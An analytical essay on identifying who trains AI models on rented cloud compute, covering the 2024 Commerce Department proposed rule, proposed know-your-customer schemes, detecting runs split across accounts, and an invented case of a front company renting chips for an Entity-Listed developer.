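The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules to carry out two presidential orders. In January 2021 President Trump told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers for attacks and then quickly moving to new ones. In October 2023 President Biden told it to cover large training runs as well.

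It covered "infrastructure as a service", which means rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. That includes both a cluster of AI chips and a free trial of a small web server.

A provider would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email, telephone number and source of payment, the locations where it would use the service, and the IP address and time of each login. A corporate customer would also have to name its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it or exercises "substantial control" over it. (Banks apply a similar 25 percent test but need only one manager's name.) Before opening the account, the provider would have to check these identities well enough to reasonably believe it knew who the customer was.

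BIS asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean. If the phrase covered anyone who directs most of what a company does, Tern Data might have had to name the people who run the laboratory behind its training run. Tern would not have had to name them if the phrase covered only its own senior managers.

The identity rules also did not apply if the customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons", a term that included any company formed in the United States. A foreign laboratory could therefore have avoided the rules by working through a Delaware company with an American owner, unless the provider's checks uncovered the arrangement.

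The reporting rule for training runs was broader. A provider would have 15 days to report any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. If the laboratory behind Tern was foreign, the rule would cover it even though it had signed nothing, as long as the operator knew about it or had deliberately avoided finding out. BIS left it to a later rule to define how large a reportable model had to be.

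The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, the security measures protecting the weights, and any unauthorised access to weights in the previous four years. However, the only identities it had to include were those of the customer and the customer's beneficial owners. A report on Tern could have been complete with only the names of Tern and the property investor, unless BIS followed up by asking whom the model was for.

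Industry groups mostly disliked the proposal. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the proposal's key terms lacked coherent definitions and that BIS had little evidence it would work. The think tank ITIF thought it would draw staff away from finding actual attacks. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts to get into networks. A front company poses a similar problem for a compute operator because its account is also valid.

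The law firm Akin Gump expected BIS to issue a final rule anyway (*Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*). BIS does not seem to have issued one. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists the document as proposed and not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order, which was the basis for the training reports, but left his own 2021 order in place.

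After that, American law required very little of cloud providers when it came to identifying who was training on their chips. According to Kharon, BIS warned in May 2025 that cloud services for training Chinese companies' models might need a licence, but only if the provider knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The main duty now comes from the November 2026 rule, which requires operators abroad to do due diligence on their customers' ownership and control.

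### Egan and Heim's scheme

The know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 would have covered far fewer customers than the Commerce Department's and examined each one more closely. It would have applied only to customers whose total computing passed a threshold. They suggested starting at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which only a handful of models had reached. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The government would revise the threshold regularly, lowering it if developers learned to get the same results with less computing, or raising it if society became better at handling the risks.

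An operator would convert the chip-hours on its bills into FLOP and keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Tern's 4,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the first warning level, after about two and a half months. The run would end two weeks later, at 60 percent of the threshold, without a full check of Tern. Egan and Heim expected few such cases, because most customers use either very little computing or far more than the threshold.

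For customers above the threshold, the operator would have these duties:

- Get proof of incorporation and the names of directors, senior managers and beneficial owners, and check them against government registers.
- Ask what the computing is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it.
- Watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose.
- Share information with other operators to catch evasion, and report high-risk customers to the government.
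- Keep records of whom it served and whom it refused.

The government would define "high-risk". Egan and Heim suggest criteria such as being on the sanctions list or the Entity List, having strong ties to a country of concern, receiving funding from an unclear source, and requesting much more computing than today's leading models need. An operator could apply the last two without knowing anything about the customer's shareholders.

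They wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, with power to make an operator suspend a customer. They also wanted real penalties, which banking history supports. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

Egan and Heim hoped that FinCEN's company ownership reports, due to begin in January 2024, would make shell companies easier to see through, but FinCEN has since exempted every American company from reporting. They expected some customers to keep hiding and suggested that officials themselves investigate and spot-check companies, which is practical when only a few customers are above the threshold. Officials would now have to rely more on those checks.

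### Records that operators already hold

An operator gets most of the technical information it needs from running its business. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), cloud providers already record the hardware each customer orders, how long the customer uses it, the traffic between servers, the data that enters and leaves, and the electricity used. Some also measure how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers don't collect the customer's code or training data.

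| Record | What it shows about the work | What it shows about the developer | What can conceal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved and hours billed | Upper limit on total FLOP | Almost nothing | A reseller that combines several customers' orders |
| Interconnect and memory use | Whether the chips share one job | Almost nothing | Privacy terms that stop the operator from measuring it |
| Data moved in and out | Rough size of the training data and the model | Where the finished weights go | Encryption (contents), or an intermediate storage service (destination) |
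| Logins and locations | Size and working hours of the team | Sometimes the team's employer | Shared accounts, private networks, a reseller's own login system |
| Support contacts | Software and faults | Who understands the run | A reseller's help desk |
| Payment source | Budget | Who funds the run | A reseller that pays from its own account |

The interconnect is the network that joins the chips. During training, chips working on separate batches of data have to combine their adjustments to the weights, typically after every step, so the traffic between servers is heavy and regular. If all 4,000 of Tern's chips exchange data in sync, they are very likely working on one job. That job could still be a weather forecast or another physics simulation, which also keeps thousands of processors in sync.

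It can also be hard to tell training from inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, blurs the difference because the chips spend much of their time generating answers. Egan and Heim thought network traffic might help separate the two but left that for later research. Seferis and Fist note that the workload records cloud companies have published for researchers don't represent leading-edge training.

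Data transfers can give a rough idea of what the customer is building. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each weight in the model and each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. Tern's run could therefore produce a model with 200 billion weights from 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At about four bytes per token, the text would take 40 terabytes. At two bytes per weight, the finished model would take 400 gigabytes. An operator that saw roughly 40 terabytes arrive at the start and a 400-gigabyte file leave at the end would have good reason to think the customer had trained a model of about that size and taken it away. Encryption would not hide the size or timing of either transfer.

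Where that last file goes matters more for identifying the developer, because the real developer ends up with the model. If the file goes to a network owned by the laboratory's sister company, the operator has a direct lead. If it goes to a storage account with another cloud company, the operator learns only which company runs the storage. The customer may also leave the weights where they are and use the model on the same chips.

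Logins are the most obvious place to look for names, but Tern's belong to engineers from a staffing agency. An operator could still notice that the engineers use email addresses issued by the laboratory, or that they always connect from its home city. Location is weak evidence by itself, because many people work remotely for foreign employers and companies often route their staff's connections through a private network in another country.

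Support requests may be more useful than logins, because large runs break down often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. At the same rate per chip, Tern's three-month run would have about 170, or nearly two a day. Somebody has to decide whether to restart from a saved copy, replace a server or change the settings. If Tern's manager always has to consult someone else before answering, the operator can ask who that is.

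The phone maker pays the operator directly, so the payment record shows from the first invoice that someone other than Tern is funding the run. The phone maker is not the developer, but it knows which laboratory is supposed to deliver a model to it, so asking it what the payment is for could identify the laboratory in one step. Sometimes no money changes hands. In one example from the 2024 proposal, an American company invests in a foreign one partly with credits for its own computing. The American company then at least knows which company it invested in.

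### Resellers

A reseller rents computing from an operator and rents it out again under its own name. If Tern rents through a reseller, the operator can still measure chip-hours, electricity, network traffic and data transfers, because the chips are in its building. But the names, support requests and payments go to the reseller, so the operator could know almost as much about the run as if Tern had rented directly, yet have no record of Tern.

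The physical records offer some help. If a reseller says it serves 40 small customers with 100 chips each, but all 4,000 chips exchange data as one group, its description is probably wrong.

The 2024 proposal would have given American resellers the same duties as other American providers. It would have required foreign resellers to have a written programme for identifying customers, and made the provider responsible for making sure they followed it. A foreign reseller that knew of a reportable training run would have had 15 days to tell the provider, which would have had to file the report with BIS within 30 days of the transaction. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix problems with its checks would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

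This arrangement depends on the reseller's honesty, and an operator may not want to scrutinize a reseller that buys a lot of computing. A stricter contract could require the reseller to tell the operator the name of every large customer. Honest resellers would have a commercial reason to object, because the operator could then approach those customers directly.

Operators now face a similar demand from their own supplier. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Nvidia asks smaller cloud companies for a list of customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment. Nvidia supplies many operators, so it might notice one customer ordering from several. But chips are scarce, and Nvidia may mainly want to know which orders are real. If an operator's direct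 customer is a reseller, the list would also name only the reseller and not the companies behind it.

### Detecting a training run split among accounts

Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers try to avoid this by splitting large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. In compute structuring, a developer divides a training run among accounts or providers, or disguises it as other work, so that no single part reaches a reporting threshold.

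Seferis and Fist argue that operators could detect this without reading anyone's code. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host a leading-edge training run.
- Each provider records the hardware, computing, network traffic and data transfers of every job.
- Each provider knows who its customers are.
- Providers share their figures on large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
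- A developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that takes much longer will be out of date.

In the first of the method's two steps, a program sorts jobs by whether they could be training. A job counts as training if the customer says it is. Otherwise, the program compares the job's total FLOP, its FLOP per second and the traffic between its servers with set thresholds. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only some counts as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ total FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which Biden's order required reports, so that the program would still flag the pieces of a divided run.

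In the second step, the program goes through every period in which one customer was active. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If their combined total or speed is too high, an inspector looks at the customer.

The limit on speed stops a developer from simply waiting for the final total to add up. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that nobody under it could train a leading-edge model in less than three or four years. For 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, or about 95 million seconds, the limit is

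10²⁶ ÷ 95 million ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

That is about 2,600 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed. Tern's 4,000 chips would exceed it on the first day, although its whole run is only an eighth of 10²⁶ FLOP. With the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act, the same calculation gives about 260 chips, and many ordinary customers would need inspecting. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms to miss fewer real runs, but they also assume there are few customers to inspect.

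They argue that detection is probably feasible, but they did not test the programs on real or simulated records, so nobody knows how often the method would miss a divided run or flag an innocent customer. Their argument about disguise is fairly convincing. A customer can add fake activity to a job, but that doesn't reduce the computing that the real training needs, so the job still exceeds the limits. The inspector then has to work out what the job is, and the method doesn't explain how.

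Training runs spread across several sites are harder to judge. With ordinary training methods, the sites would have to exchange so much data that any operator would notice. Researchers have cut this communication by a factor of about 500, but only for small models on a few dozen chips. Seferis and Fist expect a leading-edge run to leave visible, regular traffic even with such savings. They concede that their method would fail if the separate parts of a run could train with almost no communication.

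Their first assumption already looks doubtful. Completing 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at the same 40 percent utilization. Few people outside the industry had heard of Megaspeed, but it and its affiliates imported several times that many units of Nvidia hardware. If companies like that can host a leading-edge run, a group of fewer than ten well-known providers would not see every such run.

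The dependence on customer identity is a bigger problem. The second step starts from a single customer, so if the laboratory used Tern and four other companies with different owners, the program would do five separate sums and might flag none of them. Seferis and Fist write that cloud providers already have to verify their customers' identities, but Egan and Heim found no such duty in the United States before a customer got access to advanced AI chips. The 2024 proposal would have created one. Ordinary account details, such as a billing address and a card number, could be accurate for all five companies.

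An operator could partly avoid this problem by starting from network traffic instead of customer names. It could look for accounts under different names that exchange a lot of traffic, or for a large file that leaves one account shortly before a file of the same size arrives in another. Investigators could then check what the linked accounts have in common. This would produce some false matches, since thousands of unrelated customers download the same popular open models. Operators would also have to share more detailed records than Seferis and Fist propose.

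### Training runs that the schemes would miss

A developer that trains in its own data centre, as the largest technology companies do, has no outside operator to check it. Egan and Heim thought that companies using their own chips might have to keep similar records, but that the Commerce Department would probably need new authority from the president to require this. The developer is usually easier to guess then, though a company can also train a model for somebody else on its own chips.

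Other runs take place with providers outside the scheme. The 2024 proposal, for instance, did not treat an American provider's foreign subsidiary as a US provider. According to Akin Gump, some companies that commented on the proposal warned that well-meaning AI developers would move to foreign clouds to avoid the identity checks. Developers with something to hide would have even more reason to move. Egan and Heim wanted other countries to adopt matching rules and eventually to create an international body like FATF. They cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with enough power for a large training run, most of them owned by American companies. Only a minority of those sites had AI chips.

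Any fixed threshold also covers less over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two thirds each year. After three years, matching a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A government can lower the threshold, but operators would then have to check more customers. A developer that modifies a model whose weights anyone can download may need only a tiny fraction of the computing that produced it, and would probably stay below any workable threshold.

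### Customer confidentiality

Companies that rent chips from an operator generally expect it not to look at what they run. Some operators sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware encrypts a customer's data so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. A rule that made operators inspect code or training data would undermine that service, and customers with valuable secrets might leave.

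Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs no such inspection. Even if the data is encrypted, an operator knows how many chips a customer ordered, how they are connected and how many hours the customer has used. This answers the objection well when the operator only needs to know the size of the run. To find out whose run it is, the operator has to ask about people, contracts and money, which customers may also consider confidential.

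Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out chips while developing AI models of their own, so a laboratory that rents from one of them would not want a competitor's sales team to know when its next model will be finished. The operator could limit the information to a small compliance team. The 2024 proposal would have required something like this, with encrypted records and access only for employees who needed it. Alternatively, the laboratory could identify itself to a regulator, which would tell the operator only whether the rental may go ahead.

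American competition law also restricts what rival operators may tell one another about their customers. Egan and Heim note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission consider well-designed sharing of information on cyber threats unlikely to break the law, and they ask for similar guidance on computing. They also suggest private set intersection, which lets two operators find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. This could reveal that Tern rents from both operators, but it only finds matching entries, so it would not connect Tern with a differently named company working for the same laboratory.

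Another objection concerns the personal information of ordinary users. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked how its plans would affect data protection under European and Californian law. Many respondents wanted law enforcement to have easier access to internet domain records that European law had made harder to get, while others wanted any handling of customers' data to comply with the privacy laws. BIS later left national identity numbers out of the 2024 proposal, calling them unduly burdensome and unnecessary, but kept login times and internet addresses. Collecting all this from every foreigner who rents a small server seems excessive when the aim is to find a few large training runs. It is much easier to justify for a company that orders $20 million worth of chip time, and a high threshold like Egan and Heim's would exempt everyone else.

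Better hardware could eventually settle some of these disputes. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that chipmakers would need two to four years to add a feature that lets customers prove facts about a job, such as what kind of program ran, without revealing the code or data. A laboratory could then prove to the operator that its job was not a large training run. If the job was a large training run, the proof would not identify the organisation that ordered it.

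## Tracing one training run to its developer

This section uses an invented case. Plover AI, a Singapore company formed four months ago, asks to rent 4,000 H100s from a data centre operator in Malaysia for 90 days. At 40 percent of their top speed, the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Gannet Labs, a Shanghai developer on the US Entity List, owns 45 percent of Plover. Ines Moraes, the chief executive, owns 30 percent, and Karl Brandt owns 25 percent. Gannet is also lending Plover the money for the rental.

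Two explanations fit these facts. Plover may be a real start-up, with Gannet as an investor hoping for a share of its profits. Or Gannet may be the real developer, using Plover to rent chips that it could not rent under its own name without a US licence.

### Drawing the ownership graph

An ownership graph has a point for each person or company and an arrow for each shareholding. The operator should add arrows for loans and note its evidence for every arrow. Written as a list, Plover's graph looks like this:

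| From | To | Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gannet | Plover | 45% of the shares | Share register |
| Moraes | Plover | 30% of the shares | Share register |
| Brandt | Plover | 25% of the shares | Share register |
| Gannet | Plover | $18 million loan | Plover's word |
| Gannet's investors | Gannet | Many stakes, none above 20% | Gannet's website |

The operator should examine Moraes and Brandt most closely, because either could be a nominee for Gannet. Plover has share capital of $200,000, so Moraes should have paid $60,000 for her shares and Brandt $50,000 for his. Their bank statements would show whether they paid from savings or with money Gannet had sent them shortly before.

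### Applying the four tests

| Test | Result for Plover | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Not restricted, because Gannet has 45% | Proof that Moraes or Brandt holds at least 5% for Gannet |
| 25 percent | Moraes and Brandt | One person owning at least 56% of Gannet |
| Control | Unclear, but possibly Gannet | The terms of the loan |
| Ultimate parent | Plover itself, in Singapore | Proof that Gannet runs Plover as part of its group |

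The 25 percent test identifies two people but omits Plover's largest shareholder, Gannet, because the test covers only individuals. A person would need to own about 56 percent of Gannet to hold 25 percent of Plover through Gannet's 45 percent stake (0.56 × 45 = 25.2), and nobody owns that much of Gannet.

Gannet's shares alone don't determine whether it meets the control test either. Any two of the three shareholders can outvote the third, so Gannet's shares give it no more power in a simple majority vote than Brandt has. The loan could give it more, because if Gannet can demand its $18 million back at any time, Moraes and Brandt would risk bankrupting Plover by voting against Gannet.

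An operator that ran only the first, second and fourth tests would find no restriction. But it would learn that a restricted developer has a large stake in its customer, which is reason enough to keep checking.

### Do the staff and capital fit the order?

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Plover's order would cost

4,000 chips × 2,160 hours × $2 ≈ $17.3 million.

That is about 86 times the company's share capital, and Plover has six employees. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests "sanity checks" of whether a claimed activity suits the organisation. Its example is a major AI company that says it is using $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. Plover's activity suits an AI company but looks too large for one of its size.

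Size alone proves little, because an honest start-up can look like this in the week after it raises money. The operator would learn more from Plover's earlier work. Developers normally train small versions of a model before they spend $17 million on a large one, so the operator should ask where Plover did its trial runs, who wrote the code and who prepared the data. If Plover has never trained anything, somebody else probably did that work. The start-up explanation becomes much more likely if Moraes can produce invoices for trial runs and discuss what went wrong in them.

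### Tracing the money

The operator already knows that Gannet is the lender, so the next step is to read the loan agreement. Several ordinary-looking terms would matter:

- **Security.** If the weights are collateral and Plover can't repay, Gannet can take the model without ever buying it. Plover has no revenue, so this could easily happen.
- **Conversion.** If Gannet can swap the loan for new shares, it needs only ten for every 100 that exist now. It would then hold 55 of 110, exactly half.
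- **Approval rights.** A lender may reasonably want to approve new debts. A lender that approves changes to the training data is helping to direct the run.

A more careful developer would keep its name off the loan. Gannet could deposit $18 million at a bank, which would then lend the same amount to Plover with the deposit as security. The operator would see only a respectable bank as the lender, so it should also ask who guaranteed the loan. Egan and Heim suggest that a customer whose source of funds is unclear might have to explain it or lose access to the chips.

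### Naming the developer and the holder of the weights

Before it allocates any chips, the operator should require a signed statement naming the organisation that chose the model's design and data, anyone who can order changes to the run, and everyone who will receive the weights or has a right to them. Gannet should sign it too, since the loan may give it a claim on the model.

Egan and Heim acknowledge that operators can collect statements about planned use but may find them hard to verify. A false statement still gives the operator grounds to end the contract, and an honest employee may refuse to sign one. These statements offer less legal protection than they might appear to, because an operator that knows about the 45 percent stake and the loan can't simply accept Plover's assurance that Gannet is uninvolved.

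The operator can test part of the statement with arithmetic. Suppose Plover says it will train a model with 70 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens. That takes about

6 × 70 billion × 5 trillion = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or roughly a sixth of what it has ordered. Trial versions and corrections could raise the total to four times the final run, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves about a third of the order unexplained. There may be an innocent reason, such as chips that run well below 40 percent of their top speed, but the operator should ask.

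### Comparing the statement with actual use

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers add up the FLOP of all a customer's jobs, check the total against the chip-hours billed, and report it to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. These reports could help investigators afterwards, but Plover could start and finish its 90-day run between two of them, so the operator needs to compare the figures during the run.

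The weights need the closest monitoring. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a copy from the eleventh week may be nearly as useful as the final one, so a check on the last day would come too late. A model of the declared size takes up about 140 gigabytes, and the operator could hold any outgoing transfer that large until Plover confirms where it is going. A customer could send the file in small pieces, so the operator should also monitor the running total of outgoing data.

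*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stricter check called partial re-running, in which a data centre that both sides trust repeats part of a declared job. Repeating one day of Plover's run would use about 1 percent of the original computing. It could show that the declared training happened, but not whether the model was made for Plover or for Gannet.

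### Deciding what to do

The operator has four choices:

- **Accept** if the loan has ordinary terms, Plover's staff did the earlier work, and nobody else has a right to the weights. It should still monitor the run.
- **Question** if an answer is missing or inconsistent, and keep the chips back until Plover resolves it.
- **Refuse** if Plover won't show the loan agreement or name who will hold the weights.
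- **Report** if Plover has given false documents or appears to be evading the law. A report can accompany a refusal, but a customer that merely wants privacy has done nothing to report.

Suppose the loan agreement gives Gannet the final say over the training data and the right to take the weights on the last day. Gannet then directs the run and ends up with the model, so it is the real developer, even though it owns less than half of Plover. The cluster's total processing performance is about 63 million, more than five times the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule. The operator now knows that it would be supplying this computing for a company headquartered in Shanghai, so it must apply for a licence or turn the order down.

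### How often would the checks be wrong?

Even good checks produce mostly false alarms when few customers are fronts. Suppose, for illustration, that operators have 500 large customers, 10 of them fronts, and that a first check of ownership and company substance catches 80 percent of the fronts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The check would flag 8 fronts and about 24 lawful customers, so only 8 of about 32 flags would be right.

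The example now adds a second, independent check on money and control of the weights. This check catches 75 percent of fronts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| Rule for flagging a customer | Fronts caught, of 10 | Lawful customers flagged, of 490 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check flags it | 8 | About 24 | 25% |
| Both checks flag it | 6 | About 1 | 83% |
| Either check flags it | 9.5 on average | About 48 | 17% |

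Failing two checks is much stronger evidence that a customer is a front than failing one. Before any checks, the odds that a customer is a front are 10 to 490, or 1 to 49. A front is 16 times as likely as a lawful customer to fail the first check (80 ÷ 5) and 15 times as likely to fail the second (75 ÷ 5). If a customer fails the first check, the odds rise to 16 to 49. If it fails both, they rise to 240 to 49, or nearly 5 to 1.

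Requiring both flags spares almost every lawful customer but misses four fronts instead of two. A sensible policy would question customers after one flag and refuse them only after two, because answering a few questions burdens an honest customer much less than losing its chips. The order of questioning depends on how much harm a missed front could do, so a customer that orders 4,000 chips deserves more effort than one that orders 100.

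These results depend heavily on the checks being independent. If both rely on documents the customer supplied, a well-prepared front could pass both. Both checks can also wrongly flag the same lawful customer, since a new company with a foreign lender might look odd on each. If the second check cleared only half of the wrongly flagged customers, about 12 would remain alongside the 6 fronts, and only about a third of the customers flagged twice would be fronts. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as bank records or where the weights were actually sent.

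Egan and Heim suggest paying rewards to employees who report violations, as the United States does for reports of money laundering. This could reveal some of the fronts that both checks miss, because an employee at Plover could report the company even if its paperwork looked correct.

### What an international licence would have to specify

A single operator can't stop a customer from going elsewhere. If five operators each independently caught a front company 60 percent of the time, all five would refuse it about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵), leaving it a 92 percent chance of finding chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a refused customer can also divide its work among several providers or countries.

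Some researchers therefore want governments to control large training runs directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national rules that would include usage reports, data centre audits and possibly a requirement for developers to get approval before a run. These rules would eventually lead to international institutions like those for nuclear energy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international body require identity checks, including checks against global watchlists, above a computing threshold. Operators would turn away unverified users. Plover would pass a watchlist check on its own name, so a licence would need more detailed rules about who is applying.

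Plover passes a 50 percent test but might fail a control test. Countries should use the same test, because otherwise Gannet could apply wherever the test was easiest. The simplest answer is to license the organisation that directs the run and require it to name everyone who will hold the weights. Applicants would also disclose their ultimate parent and every shareholder above a low threshold, perhaps 10 percent. Those disclosures would help officials find a hidden developer, but no percentage would decide a case automatically. This is less predictable than counting shares, so officials should publish the reasons for their decisions where they can.

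A corporate group might want one licence for all its companies, but if the licence covered any affiliate, a licensed laboratory could buy a small stake in an unlicensed one and run that laboratory's training under its own licence. A licence should therefore cover only named companies and one described run. A refusal should also apply to the developer's sister companies. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies Apex Enterprise Solutions as part of the Alibaba group, but BIS's listing of Apex doesn't automatically restrict its sister companies. A similar gap in a licensing system would let a refused developer reapply through a sister company.

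The Malaysian operator can't search Singapore's register of company controllers, but Singapore's government can. When a customer tells an operator who owns it, the licensing authority in the country where the customer was formed could check that claim and tell the operator, within a fixed time, only whether it was correct. This would protect owners' privacy, and operators wouldn't have to search a dozen registers. It would fail if a government wanted to hide its own laboratory's involvement, so other governments would need the right to see the evidence and challenge the answer.

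Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act offers a model from banking. It lets American banks exchange information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. Participation is voluntary, but a bank that takes part must notify FinCEN, check that the other bank has done the same, keep the information secure and use it only for permitted purposes. In return, the law protects it from being sued for the disclosure. Banks may share the facts behind a suspicious activity report, but not the report itself or whether one exists. Under Section 314(a), investigators send banks the names of suspects through FinCEN, and the banks search their records for matches, normally within two weeks. In the EU, a 2024 regulation will allow information-sharing partnerships from July 2027.

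Compute operators have no equivalent, but a licensing law could let them share the names of a customer's owners, lenders and engineers. A second operator would then recognise Gannet's loan even if the next front company had a new name. Seferis and Fist suggest using identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy, but that would hide the connection unless the lender had an identifier too.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If an operator told every competitor about all 32 customers that the first check flagged, about 24 lawful businesses might find it hard to rent chips anywhere. Operators should share specific facts, such as "the lender can take the weights", not just a verdict that a customer is suspicious. They should also correct or delete entries that turn out to be wrong. Customers need a way to contest an entry, though investigators may sometimes have good reason to delay telling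 them that the entry exists.

**Liability.** Several parties could reasonably be responsible for an unlicensed run. BIS puts the duty to get a licence for computing that a data centre starts supplying after the chips arrive on the data centre's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer. Rules for a training licence should specify more precisely who is liable for what. The developer should be liable for training without a licence, and a company's officers for false statements they knowingly sign. The operator should be liable if it skipped the required checks or ignored the results.

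Strict liability would give operators a stronger reason to investigate, but also a reason to reject anyone unusual. An operator that hires a data company should still have a duty to check. FinCrime Institute's *FinCEN CDD Proposal*, a compliance blog post, says banks would likewise remain responsible for their checks if new rules let them rely on third-party sources.

### Cost, nationality and lost customers

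Banks' experience suggests that these checks could become expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022 and institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion. But banks have to check millions of accounts. If fully investigating a customer like Plover cost $100,000, it would add about 0.6 percent to the price of its order, and investigating all 500 large customers would cost $50 million. Some of the work costs less because customers have usually already gathered their ownership papers for a bank. Small operators would still find it harder to pay for specialists, but a shared licensing authority could do some of the work for them.

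Nationality is a poor shortcut for identifying fronts. Egan and Heim's signs of high risk include directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, internet addresses there, and large data transfers to or from it. Suppose 8 of the 10 fronts have such a director, but so do 100 of the 490 lawful customers. Flagging every customer with such a director would produce 108 flags, of which 7 percent would be correct. That is much worse than the first check in the example, and the mistakes would fall mostly on people with one kind of background.

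US law treats some companies differently based on where they are headquartered, so an operator can't ignore geography. It can ask where a company's headquarters are, who gives instructions and where the weights will go, without treating a director's nationality or former university as an answer. If Moraes had once worked in Shanghai, that would add little to what the operator could learn from Gannet's loan agreement.

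Limits on an operator's total Chinese business are cruder still. Nvidia has told foreign cloud providers to get at least 51 percent of their revenue from outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Such a limit is easy to audit, and it reduces an operator's dependence on Chinese customers. But revenue from a Shanghai hospital that analyses scans would count against the limit just as revenue from Gannet would, and an operator close to the limit would have to turn one of them away even if both rentals were legal.

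The commercial losses may already be large. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that, by the research firm's count, customers or providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business since BIS's November rule. The figure doesn't measure the loss of lawful customers, because it includes delays and presumably some business that the rule was meant to stop. Operators could reduce that loss by setting deadlines for their own checks, giving reasons for refusals and letting customers correct mistakes. A customer with a financing deadline may not be able to wait for a three-month investigation.

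Refusal also has a security drawback. Egan and Heim argued against a complete ban on Chinese access to cloud computing partly because an operator can measure a rental and shut it off at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond to the November rule by training at home and using foreign data centres to run the finished models. Foreign operators would then see less of the training. The argument for keeping such customers is strongest while a run is under way and the weights are still in the data centre, because shutting off the chips doesn't stop a customer from using a model it has already copied.
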